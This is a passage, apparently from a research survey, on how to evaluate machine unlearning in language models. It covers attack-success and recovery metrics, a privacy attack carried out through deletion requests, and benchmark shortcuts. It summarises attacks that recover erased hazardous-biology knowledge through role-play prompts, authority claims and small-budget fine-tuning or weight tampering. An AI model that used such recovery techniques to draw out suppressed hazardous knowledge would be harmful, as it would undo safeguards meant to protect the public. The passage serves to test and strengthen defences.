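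### Prompt attacks on models that pass the benchmark

Gupta and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on the TOFU biographies, then used four methods to make it forget two of the 200 authors. They first measured how close each resulting model was to the retrained reference, using a score called forget quality, where 1 is best.

For the attacks, a second model wrote eight kinds of prompt for each of the 40 questions about the two authors, and revised those that failed. These included role-play, claims of authority and text for the model to complete. A third model scored each response from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a success. The same attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time against the original model.

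| Method | Forget quality | Average attack success | Least successful kind of prompt | Most successful kind of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 47.5% | 87.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 50.0% | 85.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 45.0% | 90.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 70.0% | 95.0% |

The paper's abstract pairs forget quality above 0.91 with attack success between 72.8% and 84.3%, but the 84.3% belongs to RMU, whose forget quality was 0.765. For the three methods above 0.91, attack success ranged from 72.8% to 75.3%. Unlearning reduced attack success by just 12 to 15 percentage points, even though these models nearly matched the retrained reference on the benchmark.

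However, the attack figures probably overstate recovery. One of the forgotten authors is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, the son of the florist and the game developer in the earlier example. When a model called his parents an architect and a journalist, the scoring model counted this wrong answer as a leak. A person who checked ten responses agreed with the scoring model on seven. Some of the facts are also easy to guess. In the paper's main example of a successful attack, a prompt led the SimNPO model to answer that Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, but a model that had never seen his biography might well give the same answer.

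Gupta and colleagues report no attacks on a retrained reference, so it is unclear how much of the 72.8% is real recovery. If the reference had scored 10% under the same attacks, NPO would have removed about 19% of the recoverable knowledge (14.7 of 77.5 points). If it had scored 60%, NPO would have removed 53% (14.7 of 27.5 points). Researchers who have a reference should run every attack on it too.

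### Attacks that change the model

Che and colleagues also let the attacker alter the model. They applied eight unlearning methods to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and saved eight versions from each method's training run. With one further public model, they had 65 models to attack. Five of their 11 attacks changed only the prompt. The other six tampered with the model by disturbing its internal representations, removing some of its weights or fine-tuning it.

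They picked the best version for each method with an unlearning score:

score = [(W₀ − W) − (U₀ − U)] / (W₀ − W_random)

Here W is accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, U is utility, and W₀ and U₀ are the original model's values. Half of U comes from MT-Bench, whose long answers expose a loss of fluency, and a quarter each from the multiple-choice tests MMLU and AGIEval. The score is 0 for the original model and 1 for a model that guesses on the biology questions and loses nothing elsewhere. Representation rerouting (RR) had the highest score. It cut W from 0.70 to 0.26 and U from about 0.65 to 0.64. Random guessing gives a W of 0.25, so RR's score was (0.44 − 0.01)/0.45, or 0.96.

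The next table adds attacks, which the score does not account for. Its last column shows how much of the accuracy removed by each method the best tampering attack restored.

| Method | Unlearning score | Accuracy on ordinary questions | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Share of lost accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.00 | 70% | 75% | 71% | – |
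| RR | 0.96 | 26% | 28% | 66% | 91% |
| ELM | 0.95 | 24% | 38% | 71% | All |
| PB&J | 0.85 | 31% | 32% | 64% | 85% |
| RMU | 0.84 | 26% | 34% | 57% | 70% |
| RepNoise | 0.78 | 29% | 30% | 65% | 88% |
| RMU + LAT | 0.73 | 32% | 39% | 64% | 84% |
| GradDiff | 0.17 | 25% | 27% | 67% | 93% |
| TAR | 0.09 | 28% | 29% | 36% | 19% |

Only TAR resisted tampering, but it had badly damaged the model, whose MT-Bench score was 0.12, compared with 0.78 for the original. With every other method, the model regained at least 70% of the lost accuracy. If the accuracy after tampering replaces W in the formula, RR's score drops from 0.96 to about 0.07.

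Che and colleagues give a limit of 16 training steps and 128 examples for these attacks, although their appendix lists some fine-tuning attacks with 50 steps and 400 examples. Either budget requires a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the model, but a report should state the budget consistently because it is part of the attacker's description.

In one test, a single training step on harmless biology papers raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* also reports recovering most of the supposedly unlearned abilities, in one case by fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples. A company that sells fine-tuning therefore can't rely on screening customers' data for hazardous text.

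Harmless training data also make the result easier to interpret, because an attacker who trains the model on hazardous papers may be teaching it new facts rather than recovering old ones. For this reason, *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) recommends that evaluations add as little information as possible to the model.

### Reporting every attacker and the highest recovery

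Unlearning reports can follow the agencies' worst-case rule. At each strength setting, the researcher reports the recovery achieved by every attacker and marks the highest. If R_a(s) is the recovery by attacker a at setting s, the highest is

R(s) = max over a of R_a(s)

Readers need separate figures for each attacker because methods can rank differently depending on the attacker. In the table above, RR does better than RMU against prompts (28% and 34%) but worse against tampering (66% and 57%). Readers also need these figures at each setting because the strongest attacker may change as suppression increases, as it does in the 2001 formulas for added noise. Che and colleagues had eight versions of each method, but their main comparison uses the one that scored best before the attacks. Another version might have held up better after them.

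An average over attackers can also hide the strongest one. In Gupta and colleagues' results, NPO has the lowest average attack success, but SimNPO has the lowest maximum, 85.0% against NPO's 87.5%. That difference is one question out of 40 and may well be chance. The highest of several noisy results tends to be too high. To correct for this, a researcher could use half of the questions to find the strongest attack and report its success on the other half.

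The report should also state how many attempts the attacker gets. An attacker who tries all eight kinds of prompt on every question will get at least as many correct answers as the best single kind produces. But this attacker may also get conflicting answers to the same question and have no way to tell which is true. The census office relied on this kind of uncertainty.

The highest recovery covers only the attacks tested, but Che and colleagues found a partial remedy. Their best fine-tuning attack matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, and a secret prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60. A developer worried about prompts that nobody has invented yet can use fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what those prompts could recover, even for a model that customers can't fine-tune.

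### Matching the attacker to the deployment

One objection to this rule is that a strong enough attacker makes every method look useless. If the attacker always holds the weights, the highest recovery will usually be close to the original model's level, and the chart won't help anyone choose a method. Brimhall and colleagues' standard is even stricter. They prove that using differential privacy to meet it, even against an attacker with only the normal interface, would leave a model no more useful than an untrained one.

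The figure to use is the highest recovery among the attackers that are realistic for the deployment. The ICO takes a similar approach in its guidance. It asks for very robust protection when an organization releases data to the public, since the organization can't take the data back, and allows more detail when access is limited to a known group. Publishing a model's weights is like releasing data to the public. Suppose one company offers the RR model only through a chat window and another publishes the model's weights. The first company's figure is 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the second's is 66%, so the unlearning is worthwhile for the first company but nearly worthless for the second.

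This gives developers an incentive to assume a weak attacker. But even a closed model may leak, and the ICO tells organizations to consider hackers and rogue employees. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* points out that a lack of reported breaches is weak evidence of safety, because an attacker exploiting a breach has little reason to report it. The paper also recommends assuming that the attacker may know how the protection works. A developer should therefore publish the results for every attacker tested, state which results apply to the planned deployment, and explain why the others don't. Someone who plans to use the same method in an open model can then find the result that applies to them.

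### Risk to people who did not ask for deletion

Deleting one person's data can expose someone else's. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 23 values: ten 0s, twelve 1s, and one that is either 1/4 or 3/4. An organization publishes the median, which is the 12th value in order, a 1. An attacker who contributed one of the 1s then asks for its deletion. The organization now publishes the lower of the two middle values among the remaining 22. This is the 11th value, the 1/4 or 3/4, and it belongs to a person who made no deletion request. The organization has exposed it while doing exactly what unlearning aims for, which is to recalculate the result as if the deleted value had never been there.

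Cohen and colleagues prove that deletion can expose data that would otherwise stay private. This answers the objection that the fault might lie with the median, which always reveals somebody's value. They construct a task that an algorithm can perform with differential privacy as long as nobody deletes anything. If the algorithm must retrain after each deletion, an attacker who controls a few of the records can reconstruct almost the whole dataset. The number of records the attacker must control grows with the size of the dataset, but it can grow arbitrarily slowly.

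The attack works because the number of records of a certain kind determines which questions about the data the algorithm answers. Each time the attacker deletes one of these records, the algorithm answers a different set of questions, and eventually the attacker has enough answers to work out everyone else's data. The task is artificial, and the proof does not show how large the risk is for a language model.

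A chart of recovery against retained capability does not show this risk. Recovery concerns only the forget set, and the recalculated median would match a retrained reference perfectly. A leak can even raise the retained capability score, since a model's TOFU utility rises when it answers more questions correctly about the remaining authors.

When the data are about people, a report should include, as a third figure, how much more an attacker learns about the retained people from seeing both versions than from seeing only the first. Cohen and colleagues similarly define a safe update as one from which an attacker learns nothing about the remaining data beyond what the first release and the deleted values already reveal. An organization that publishes a total and later subtracts a deleted value meets this definition, because anyone who knew the value could have done the subtraction.

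## Choosing the two measures

After naming its attackers, a report needs one number for how much each attacker recovers and another for how much capability the model retains. Researchers can choose from dozens of measures for each, and their choice can determine whether a method appears to work.

### Five measures of recovery

Suppose a model was trained on the answer "His father was a florist", about the fictional author from the earlier example, and should now have forgotten it. The table below applies five common measures to this answer, using Dorna and colleagues' definitions.

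| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | The probability that the model gives to the correct answer | If each of the five words gets 0.9, the answer gets 0.9⁵, or 0.59 |
| ROUGE | The overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, counting words in the same order | "His father was a doctor" shares four of the five words and scores 0.8 |
| Extraction strength | The largest share of the answer that the model completes exactly when given the rest | A model that needs "His father" before it can finish the sentence scores 0.6 |
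| Truth ratio | The probability of a correct answer divided by the combined probability of that answer and an incorrect one | Probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 give 0.75; a model with no preference scores 0.5 |
| Membership inference | The chance that an attack ranks a forgotten text above one that the model never saw | 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is a perfect attack |

ROUGE is a poor measure of factual knowledge. In the example, the wrong answer scores 0.8, while the correct answer "A florist" contains only two of the five words and scores 0.4. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, compared ROUGE with human judgments on 360 questions and found poor agreement. They replaced it with a language model that is given the question, the correct answer and the response, and classifies the response as right or wrong. Its classifications matched the human judgments almost perfectly.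 Gupta and colleagues' results showed that some such judges are less accurate, so researchers who use one should check a sample of its classifications by hand and publish the rate of agreement.

In the table's version of the truth ratio, a higher value means more knowledge. The original TOFU version divides the smaller probability by the larger, so it peaks at 1 when the model has no preference. TOFU's forget quality score is the result of a statistical test of whether the unlearned model and the retrained reference have the same distribution of truth ratios. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* reports that this score is highly sensitive to which reference answers the benchmark uses, and proposes instead comparing the distributions of text that the two models produce.

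Membership inference, unlike the other four, tests whether a text was in the training data, not what the text said. The simplest version classifies a text as training data if the model predicts it unusually well. Membership inference is suitable for testing whether a model has unlearned a clinic's files, but it is nearly irrelevant to hazardous biology, since it hardly matters if an attacker learns that a model was trained on a virology textbook.

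### Testing the measures

A good measure gives a high score to a model that knows the target and a low score to one that doesn't. Dorna and colleagues tested this with 60 copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Thirty had learned the facts about 20 TOFU authors from the original questions and answers, reworded answers or biographies. The other 30 had not learned them, but some had trained on the same questions with wrong answers, so a measure that rewards familiar phrasing would wrongly give those models high scores. A measure's faithfulness is the probability that it scores a random model from the first group higher than a random model from the second.

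They then tested the measures' robustness in two ways, using roughly 400 unlearned models produced by eight methods. First, they stored the models' weights at 4-bit precision. This adds no information, so if a measure rises afterwards, it was probably too low before. The quantization score is the measure's value before quantization divided by its value after, capped at 1, so a measure that doubles scores 0.5.

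Second, Dorna and colleagues trained each unlearned model and the retrained references for one pass over the forgotten material. The relearning score is the reference's gain divided by the unlearned model's gain, again capped at 1. If the unlearned model gains 0.4 and the reference gains 0.2, the measure scores 0.5, because the faster recovery suggests that some knowledge had survived. They excluded models that had lost more than 20% of their utility or that still appeared to know the facts according to the measure under test.

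The next table shows these results beside those of a similar test in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026). Robustness combines the quantization and relearning scores.

| Measure | Faithfulness, 2025 | Robustness, 2025 | Faithfulness, 2026 | Robustness, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
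| Answer probability | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Membership inference, four versions | 0.81–0.93 | 0.48–0.57 | 0.82–0.91 | 0.58–0.68 |
| Unlearning depth score | – | – | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Extraction strength had the best overall result in the 2025 test, probably because the model has to finish the answer exactly and the fact often comes near the end. A model that knows only how such answers usually begin gets no credit. Most of the membership tests separated the two groups well, but their robustness was only about 0.5. A developer who relied on them could approve a model whose knowledge returns after a small change to its weights.

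Robustness matters most to researchers who can't run the attacks themselves. A report that covers attackers at every level of strength measures recovery after fine-tuning directly, so it depends more on faithfulness than on robustness.

### Looking for knowledge inside the model

The unlearning depth score is Lee and colleagues' own measure. A language model processes text in layers, each of which passes a list of numbers to the next. Lee and colleagues run the original model on a question but, at one layer, replace its numbers with those from the retrained reference. If the correct answer then becomes less likely, the original model's numbers at that layer carried knowledge that the reference lacks. They repeat the swap with numbers from the unlearned model and calculate

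erasure at a layer = drop with the unlearned model's numbers / drop with the reference's numbers

where each drop is in the log-probability of the answer. They limit the ratio to between 0 and 1 and average it over the layers, giving more weight to layers where the reference causes a larger drop. The score is 0 if the knowledge is intact and 1 if it is as absent as in the reference, so recovery is 1 minus the score.

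In one example, the fact to be unlearned was that an author wrote historical fiction. At layer 13, the reference's numbers caused a drop of 1.299 and the unlearned model's numbers caused a drop of 0.299, so erasure at that layer was 23%. The overall score was 0.21, compared with 0.80 from an older technique that reads each layer through the model's fixed output stage. Unlearning had apparently changed how the model stored the fact without removing it.

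Lee and colleagues also scored models trained without a known share of the forget set. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.15 when 10% of the set was left out, 0.50 when half was left out and 1 when all of it was. Readers can therefore interpret a score of 0.50 as roughly the knowledge of a model trained on half of the forget set. Little and colleagues similarly express the risk of synthetic data as a sample size.

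The score needs the weights of all three models. The second set of swaps alone, without the reference, ranked 150 unlearned models in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.994), but then the scale has no fixed upper end. The procedure is also not a realistic attack, because it uses the original model to read the unlearned model's numbers, and anyone with the original could ask it the question directly. A low score shows that traces remain, but not that an attacker with only the unlearned model could use them. Lee and colleagues also changed the robustness formulas to penalize falls in a measure as well as rises, and they used fewer unlearned models, so the two sets of robustness figures are not strictly comparable.

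Both tests used TOFU and a small text-only model. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) ran the same kind of test on 13 measures for a model that reads images as well as text. BLEU, another measure of word overlap, did best, with a faithfulness of 0.91 and a robustness of 0.99. The truth ratio, which was faithful but not robust in the text-only tests, was very robust here (nearly 1.00) but less faithful (0.81). Extraction strength was not among the 13. Someone working with a new kind of model should therefore repeat the test on a few models with known training data rather than adopt the measure that did best in another setting.

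### Correcting for guesses

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions includes lucky guesses. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. Solving for k gives (accuracy − 25%)/75%. Dividing this by the same quantity for the original model gives

recovery = (accuracy − 25) / (original accuracy − 25)

Yang and colleagues' original model scored 63.7% on hazardous biology. If an unlearned version scored 30%, recovery would be 5/38.7, or 13%. If it scored 50%, recovery would be 25/38.7, or 65%. A reader who divided 30 by 63.7 would wrongly conclude that nearly half of the knowledge was left in the first case. The correction also makes Che and colleagues' results easier to interpret. Their RR model scored 28% after the best prompt attack, which is a recovery of only 7%.

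Small differences from 25% can easily arise by chance. On 1,000 questions, a model that only guesses will usually score between 22% and 28%, which corresponds to a recovery of about −8% to 8% in the biology example.

A score well below 25% suggests hidden knowledge, because systematically avoiding the right answer requires information about which answer is right. A model that scores 10% on 1,000 questions is probably using retained knowledge to avoid the correct answers. An attacker could rule out the model's choice, guess among the other three, and be right 30% of the time. Before concluding that a model has hidden knowledge, a researcher should check for simpler explanations, such as refusals counted as wrong answers, or a model that always picks the same letter when that letter is rarely correct. The formula gives −39% for the model that scores 10%, and the report should print the negative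 number rather than round it to zero.

Guessing becomes a larger problem when the attacker has many tries. Singh and colleagues count a fact as forgotten only if the model fails on all 15 rewordings of the question, both when they are asked alone and when they follow three questions and answers on material the model was meant to retain. On four-option questions, a model guessing independently on each of 15 rewordings would be right at least once 98.7% of the time. They therefore wrote 100 open questions about five historical topics, including the Salem witch trials, whose answers are specific names, dates or places. Their strict scoring raised measured accuracy by 31% for the original model and by up to 43% for unlearned ones. Since the original's score rises too, researchers calculating a recovery figure should give both models the same test.

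### Over-forgetting and the meaning of zero

On open-ended questions, the zero point is usually the retrained reference model's score, and a model that scores below it has over-forgotten. Dorna and colleagues rate forgetting from 0 to 1, where higher means more forgetting. The reference scores 0.31 because it can still predict parts of the answers, while a model unlearned with the GradDiff method scored 0.97. The same model scored 0.003 out of 1 on their privacy measure, which compares a model's membership-inference results with the reference's.

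The privacy score is so low because over-forgetting leaves its own trace. If a model finds a deleted text much less likely than similar texts it never saw, an attacker can look for the texts that it predicts worst. A membership score of 0.1 is as revealing as 0.9, since the attacker only has to reverse each guess. Lee and colleagues include a version of membership inference that allows for this:

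privacy = 1 − |A − A_ref| / A_ref

where A is the attack's score on the unlearned model and A_ref its score on the reference. If these are 0.1 and 0.5, privacy is only 0.2. Their depth score, however, stops at 1 and so can't show over-forgetting.

A badly damaged model can also do well in tests of resistance to attack, because it is hard to extract facts from a model that can barely answer anything. In Chen and colleagues' comparison of ten methods, plain gradient ascent had the highest robustness, 0.88, but its utility was 0.07, compared with 0.42 for the original model.

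In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) reject the retrained reference as a standard and propose a guaranteed limit on unwanted outputs. Their definition requires the model to give acceptable outputs on retained material at least 1 − α of the time, and to avoid giving the target output on forget-set material at least β of the time. The developer defines these outputs and chooses α and β. If β is 0.99, for instance, at most 1% of answers on forget-set material could reveal a person's private information.

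Their best argument is that the reference may itself produce the unwanted output. They show pictures of SpongeBob SquarePants from an image generator whose training data, a collection of openly licensed images, did not include him. Retraining can't help the copyright owner when there is nothing to delete. They also retrained an image classifier without its forget set. Its accuracy on those images fell from 84% to 33%. But when the classifier could list several plausible labels, the true one was missing only about 8% of the time, compared with 6% before. (The paper's table labels these values 0.08% and 0.06%, but they appear to be fractions.)

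There are two more good reasons not to judge unlearning by a model's weights or training log. First, a model whose weights are close to the reference model's can still behave differently. In five image classifiers, changing the weights by at most 2% reduced accuracy by between 12% and 82%. Second, a dishonest developer could forge a training log that appears to prove the deletion. Neither reason applies to comparing the unlearned model's outputs with the reference model's, as most benchmarks do.

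The reference is useful because it distinguishes between what a model learned from the deleted data and what it could have guessed anyway. It also exposes over-forgetting, which a limit on outputs may not. For example, a model that writes gibberish whenever the target comes up can satisfy Alkhatib and colleagues' condition on the forget set. They object that a fixed response would show outsiders which material the developer had removed, but their definition rules out such a response only if the developer's criterion for outputs does.

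A guarantee also needs many test questions. To show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of answers leak, a developer must ask 299 independently chosen questions and find no leaks. A developer who asked all 20 of TOFU's questions about one author and found no leaks could claim, with the same confidence, only that at most 14% of answers leak. The guarantee applies to questions like those in the test. Alkhatib and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail when people deliberately probe for the forgotten material, and that controlling outputs may not satisfy data-protection law, which is mainly about how organizations process data.

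The better zero point depends on the reason for unlearning. When someone asks a company to delete her records, the reference is better, because she can reasonably demand that the model not use her data, but she can't reasonably demand that it never guess her birthplace. For instructions on making a pathogen, a limit is better, because the harm is the same however the model learned them.

A report can give both recovery relative to a reference model and accuracy against a fixed limit. Suppose the original model answers 80% of the forget-set questions correctly, the reference 10% and the unlearned model 12%. Recovery relative to the reference is then 2/70, or 3%, but both the unlearned model and the reference far exceed an accuracy limit of 1%. If the unlearned model answered none of the questions correctly, it would meet the limit, but its recovery would be −14%, a sign of over-forgetting.

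### The worst-protected records

Average recovery can be low even when a few people have no protection. Suppose a membership attack does no better than a coin toss on 95 of 100 deleted records but is always right about the other five. Its average accuracy is 52.5%, which looks safe.

Most membership tests don't even find those five records, because they apply one rule to everybody. Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, call these population-level attacks. Example-level attacks build a separate test for each record. The difference matters most for unusual records, as in this invented example:

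| Record | Typical confidence of models that never saw it | Confidence of the unlearned model |
|---|---|---|
| A common sentence | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| An unusual sentence | 0.10 | 0.40 |

If an attack treats any confidence above 0.5 as a sign of training, it flags the common sentence but not the unusual one. Yet a confidence of 0.40 is strong evidence that the model was trained on the unusual sentence, because models that weren't trained on it are much less confident.

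An attack called LiRA finds these typical values by training many models with a given record and many without it, then tests which group better explains the observed confidence. Hayes and colleagues adapted it to unlearning as a test called U-LiRA, which compares models that unlearned the record with models that were never trained on it. Training so many models is practical for small classifiers and some fine-tuning experiments, but not for a large language model. An option that needs less compute is to calculate extraction strength for each record and report the worst few percent beside the average. This will still miss records that only a dedicated membership test would detect.

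Forgetting can also vary by type of fact. Lee and colleagues examined a model that had learned to say "I don't know" about the authors it was meant to forget. Its depth score was 0.62 on yes/no questions but at most 0.05 on names, book titles and other details. Testing the model mainly with yes/no questions would lead someone to greatly overestimate the erasure.

Retained records need the same attention. Fu and colleagues ran a membership attack on image classifiers before and after full retraining without the forget set. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the attack correctly identified 80% of the retained images as members before retraining and 91% after. On three other datasets, the share rose by 7 to 11 percentage points. These figures don't include how often the attack wrongly flagged unseen images, so part of the increase could come from the attack labeling more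 images as members overall. But they suggest that evaluations of ordinary models should also measure the exposure of people whose data was not deleted, which Cohen and colleagues proved possible for an artificial task.

### General and specific utility

Statistical agencies distinguish between general and specific utility, a distinction that is useful for measuring retained capability. General utility is how closely the protected data resemble the original data as a whole. One way to test it is to mix the two sets of records and see whether a classifier can tell them apart. Specific utility is whether a particular analysis still gives the right result, such as the association between locality and occupation in Shlomo's Israeli sample. A dataset can have high general utility but low specific utility, or the reverse.

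An unlearned model's general utility is how closely its behavior on ordinary requests resembles the original model's. Singh and colleagues estimate this with a win rate. An automated judge compares the two models' responses to the same instructions, and the win rate is the unlearned model's wins plus half of the ties, divided by the number of comparisons. A win rate of 0.5 means the judge favored neither model overall.

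Specific utility is performance on particular tasks. Nobody can list every task for a general-purpose model, so a report should sample from several tiers:

| Tier | Possible tests | Damage to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Material close to the target | The remaining TOFU authors; college virology if the target is hazardous biology | Forgetting that spreads to related facts |
| Distant knowledge | Real authors; MMLU | A general loss of facts |
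| Fluency | A measure of repetition; a classifier that detects gibberish | Broken or looping text |
| Abilities | GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems; IFEval, a test of following instructions | Loss of reasoning or obedience to instructions |

Singh and colleagues report results for the first three tiers and the win rate, using their historical questions and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. JensUn is their own method. The figure for variety of wording falls when a model repeats itself.

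| Model | Win rate | Forgotten facts (worst case) | Related facts | MMLU | Variety of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 76.0% | 60.1% | 59.6% | 637 |
| JensUn | 0.48 | 0.0% | 56.0% | 57.7% | 625 |
| GradDiff | 0.22 | 2.0% | 46.8% | 57.5% | 442 |
| SimNPO | 0.10 | 32.0% | 50.4% | 57.7% | 101 |
| RMU | 0.37 | 12.0% | 59.1% | 49.6% | 618 |

GradDiff, SimNPO and JensUn are within 0.2 points of one another on MMLU, but their win rates are 0.22, 0.10 and 0.48. RMU kept nearly all of the related facts but lost ten points on MMLU, so a model can retain knowledge close to the target and still be damaged elsewhere.

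MMLU misses this damage because researchers score whichever option the model assigns the highest probability, so a model that can no longer write a sentence may still score well. Fan and colleagues found that models unlearned with NPO and RMU retained similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but the NPO models did much worse on GSM8K and IFEval, which require written answers.

Combining the tiers into one number can hide the damage again. TOFU's model utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores, three each for the retained authors, real authors and world facts. If each group had one score, a model scoring 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 would have a harmonic mean of 0.54, the same as a model scoring 0.54 on all three. A report should therefore give each tier's score separately, even if its main chart shows only the tier that matters most for the deployment.

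### Small changes that the benchmarks miss

These benchmarks usually test forgotten and retained material in separate questions, but a user may ask about both at once. In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% used separate forget and retain tests. They then made small changes to the popular benchmarks, assuming a harmless user rather than an attacker.

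One TOFU test put a question about a forgotten author and one about a retained author in the same prompt. The retrained reference model made up an answer about the first author and answered correctly about the second, as a good unlearned model should. A model trained to refuse questions about forgotten authors refused both. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect forbidden questions, treated the whole prompt as harmless and named the forgotten author. More often, both methods treated the whole prompt as forbidden, so their scores on the retained questions fell sharply. A gradient-ascent model's score was much more stable, but it was lower to begin with.

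The WMDP test replaced one wrong option in the retained multiple-choice questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the unlearning data, and left the correct answer in place. Overall MMLU accuracy fell by 12% for the original model and by 27% for RMU. In college biology, it fell by 2% and 20%, respectively. A variant of RMU designed to resist attacks did worse than random guessing in every category tested. The original model's results show that part of the loss is ordinary sensitivity to the wording of options, but unlearning made the loss much larger.

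Thaker and colleagues also showed how easily a method can exploit a benchmark. Every TOFU question or answer contains the author's name, so they built a filter that refuses whenever a forgotten name appears. It blocked at least 99.7% of the forget-set questions and answered every retained question correctly, without changing the model. ECO's classifier had a similar shortcut on WMDP. The test software adds a heading that names the subject to every question, and only the retained subjects had "college" in their names. Without the heading, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%.

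Work in 2025 and 2026 has fixed some of these problems. Dorna and colleagues test models on paraphrased questions, because TOFU otherwise reuses its training questions. Singh and colleagues use separate paraphrases for training and evaluation. They also put retained examples before each forget-set question, which can draw out knowledge that survives. When they checked whether refusals spread to related questions, they found refusals or broken answers in only 4.2% of 4,000 responses. Members of Thaker's group have since released BLUR, a benchmark built around overlap between forgotten and retained material, though Fan and colleagues note that its only attack is relearning from data similar to the forget set.

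The main measures of retained capability in these papers still use retained questions on their own. Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that their framework inherits the weaknesses Thaker's group identified, including the division into forget and retain sets. Chen and colleagues also still tune on the test data, choosing each method's best version with the same data they use to report its forgetting and utility.

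Researchers can fill part of this gap with existing questions. They can ask each retained question once alone and once alongside a forget-set question, scoring only the answer to the retained question. Running the same prompts on the original model and, if there is one, the retrained reference would show how much of any drop comes from unlearning and how much from asking two questions at once.

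## Varying the strength and drawing the frontier

After fixing the attackers and the two measures, a researcher can sweep one method across different strengths, making a version of the model at each strength and measuring its recovery and retained capability. The versions should range from one that barely differs from the original to one that no longer shows the target. Plotting the results together gives the unlearning counterpart of an R-U map.

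### Choosing a setting and covering its range

The researcher first needs a setting that changes the suppression strength. PINT, the method of Shkabrii and colleagues, has an adjustable weight on its forget loss, and a weight of zero leaves the model unchanged. With plain gradient ascent, the researcher can vary only the learning rate and the number of steps. Zehavi and colleagues use a method called SCALPEL, which finds features in the model's internal representations that respond to the target and subtracts them whenever they appear. A factor α controls how much it subtracts. The researcher can change α without retraining, so each extra point on the frontier requires only another evaluation. The researcher can also vary the strength after training by mixing the unlearned model's weights with the original's.

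When several settings matter, the frontier can use points from runs that vary any of them. Shkabrii and colleagues ran each method at many combinations of settings and drew the frontier over all the runs. They started from a published configuration and widened the ranges in both directions until the runs went from almost no change to the target level of forgetting. They then added values wherever a small change in a setting had a large effect. In their samples from PINT, answers at a weak setting were fluent but often still contained the facts the model was meant to forget. At a moderate setting, many answers replaced those facts with plausible inventions, and some were gibberish. At a strong setting, the model mostly gave no answer.

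The search range can easily be too narrow. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested nine methods on two models that read images as well as text. Eight of the methods have a learning rate, and the search covered four values for each. On both models, the selected value was at the end of the range for six of the eight methods, so a better value may lie outside it. When the best value is at the edge of the range, researchers should extend the range and search again.

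Too few points can also hide the useful settings. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) sweeps the retain weight in GradDiff, which adds a retain term to gradient ascent. At weights of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, accuracy on the forget-set questions was 68%, 0%, 4% and 60%. Accuracy rose between 1 and 5, as expected, because a larger retain weight should protect more knowledge, but the smallest weight gave the least forgetting. Someone who tested only 0.5 and 5 would conclude that GradDiff causes little forgetting.

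### Adding points where the curve is steep

Evenly spaced settings waste runs, because most of the change often happens within a narrow range. Zehavi and colleagues therefore use earlier results to choose each new setting. They start with a very small α and a very large one, then find the two neighboring settings with the largest gap in the probability the model gives to the forgotten answers, prioritizing gaps that fall between 0.05 and 0.70. They next test √(α₁α₂), the midpoint of the two settings on a logarithmic scale.

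Suppose α = 1 leaves the probability at 0.90 and α = 100 reduces it to 0.02. The next test is at α = 10. If the probability there is 0.60, the larger drop is between 10 and 100, so the following test is at about 32.

This search assumes that forgetting increases steadily with strength. In the GradDiff sweep above, accuracy at the two extremes differs by only eight points, so the search might stop before finding the settings that work. Testing a few evenly spaced values first guards against this.

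With methods that change the weights, a researcher can get extra points from one run by saving the model at intervals short enough to capture it before it collapses. At the learning rate Zehavi and colleagues had selected for GradDiff, the targeted knowledge disappeared during the first pass over the data, so every model saved at the end of a pass had already collapsed. They switched to saving the model every 20 steps.

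### Repeating the runs

Chance enters an unlearning experiment twice, when someone trains the original model and again when someone unlearns from it. Researchers often repeat only the unlearning, because it is cheaper. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, show why this isn't enough. A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, so a new seed gives a new run. If a researcher trains I models and unlearns J times from each, the variance of the average score is

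(σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / J) / I

where σ²_train is the variance due to training and σ²_unlearn the variance due to unlearning. Raising J shrinks only the second term.

Lanyon and colleagues estimated both variances for image classifiers, using 75 trained models and ten unlearning runs from each. For the UNSIR method, training contributed an average variance of 38.6 squared percentage points in forget-set accuracy, and unlearning contributed 22.9. With those values, ten unlearning runs from one trained model give a standard error of 6.4 points, while one run from each of ten trained models gives 2.5 points.

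Error bars from repeated runs on one trained model are most misleading for deterministic methods, which give the same result every time and therefore an error bar of zero. But for SSD, one such method, the average variance between trained models was 455, a standard deviation of about 21 points.

Training more models is expensive, so the best J depends on the costs:

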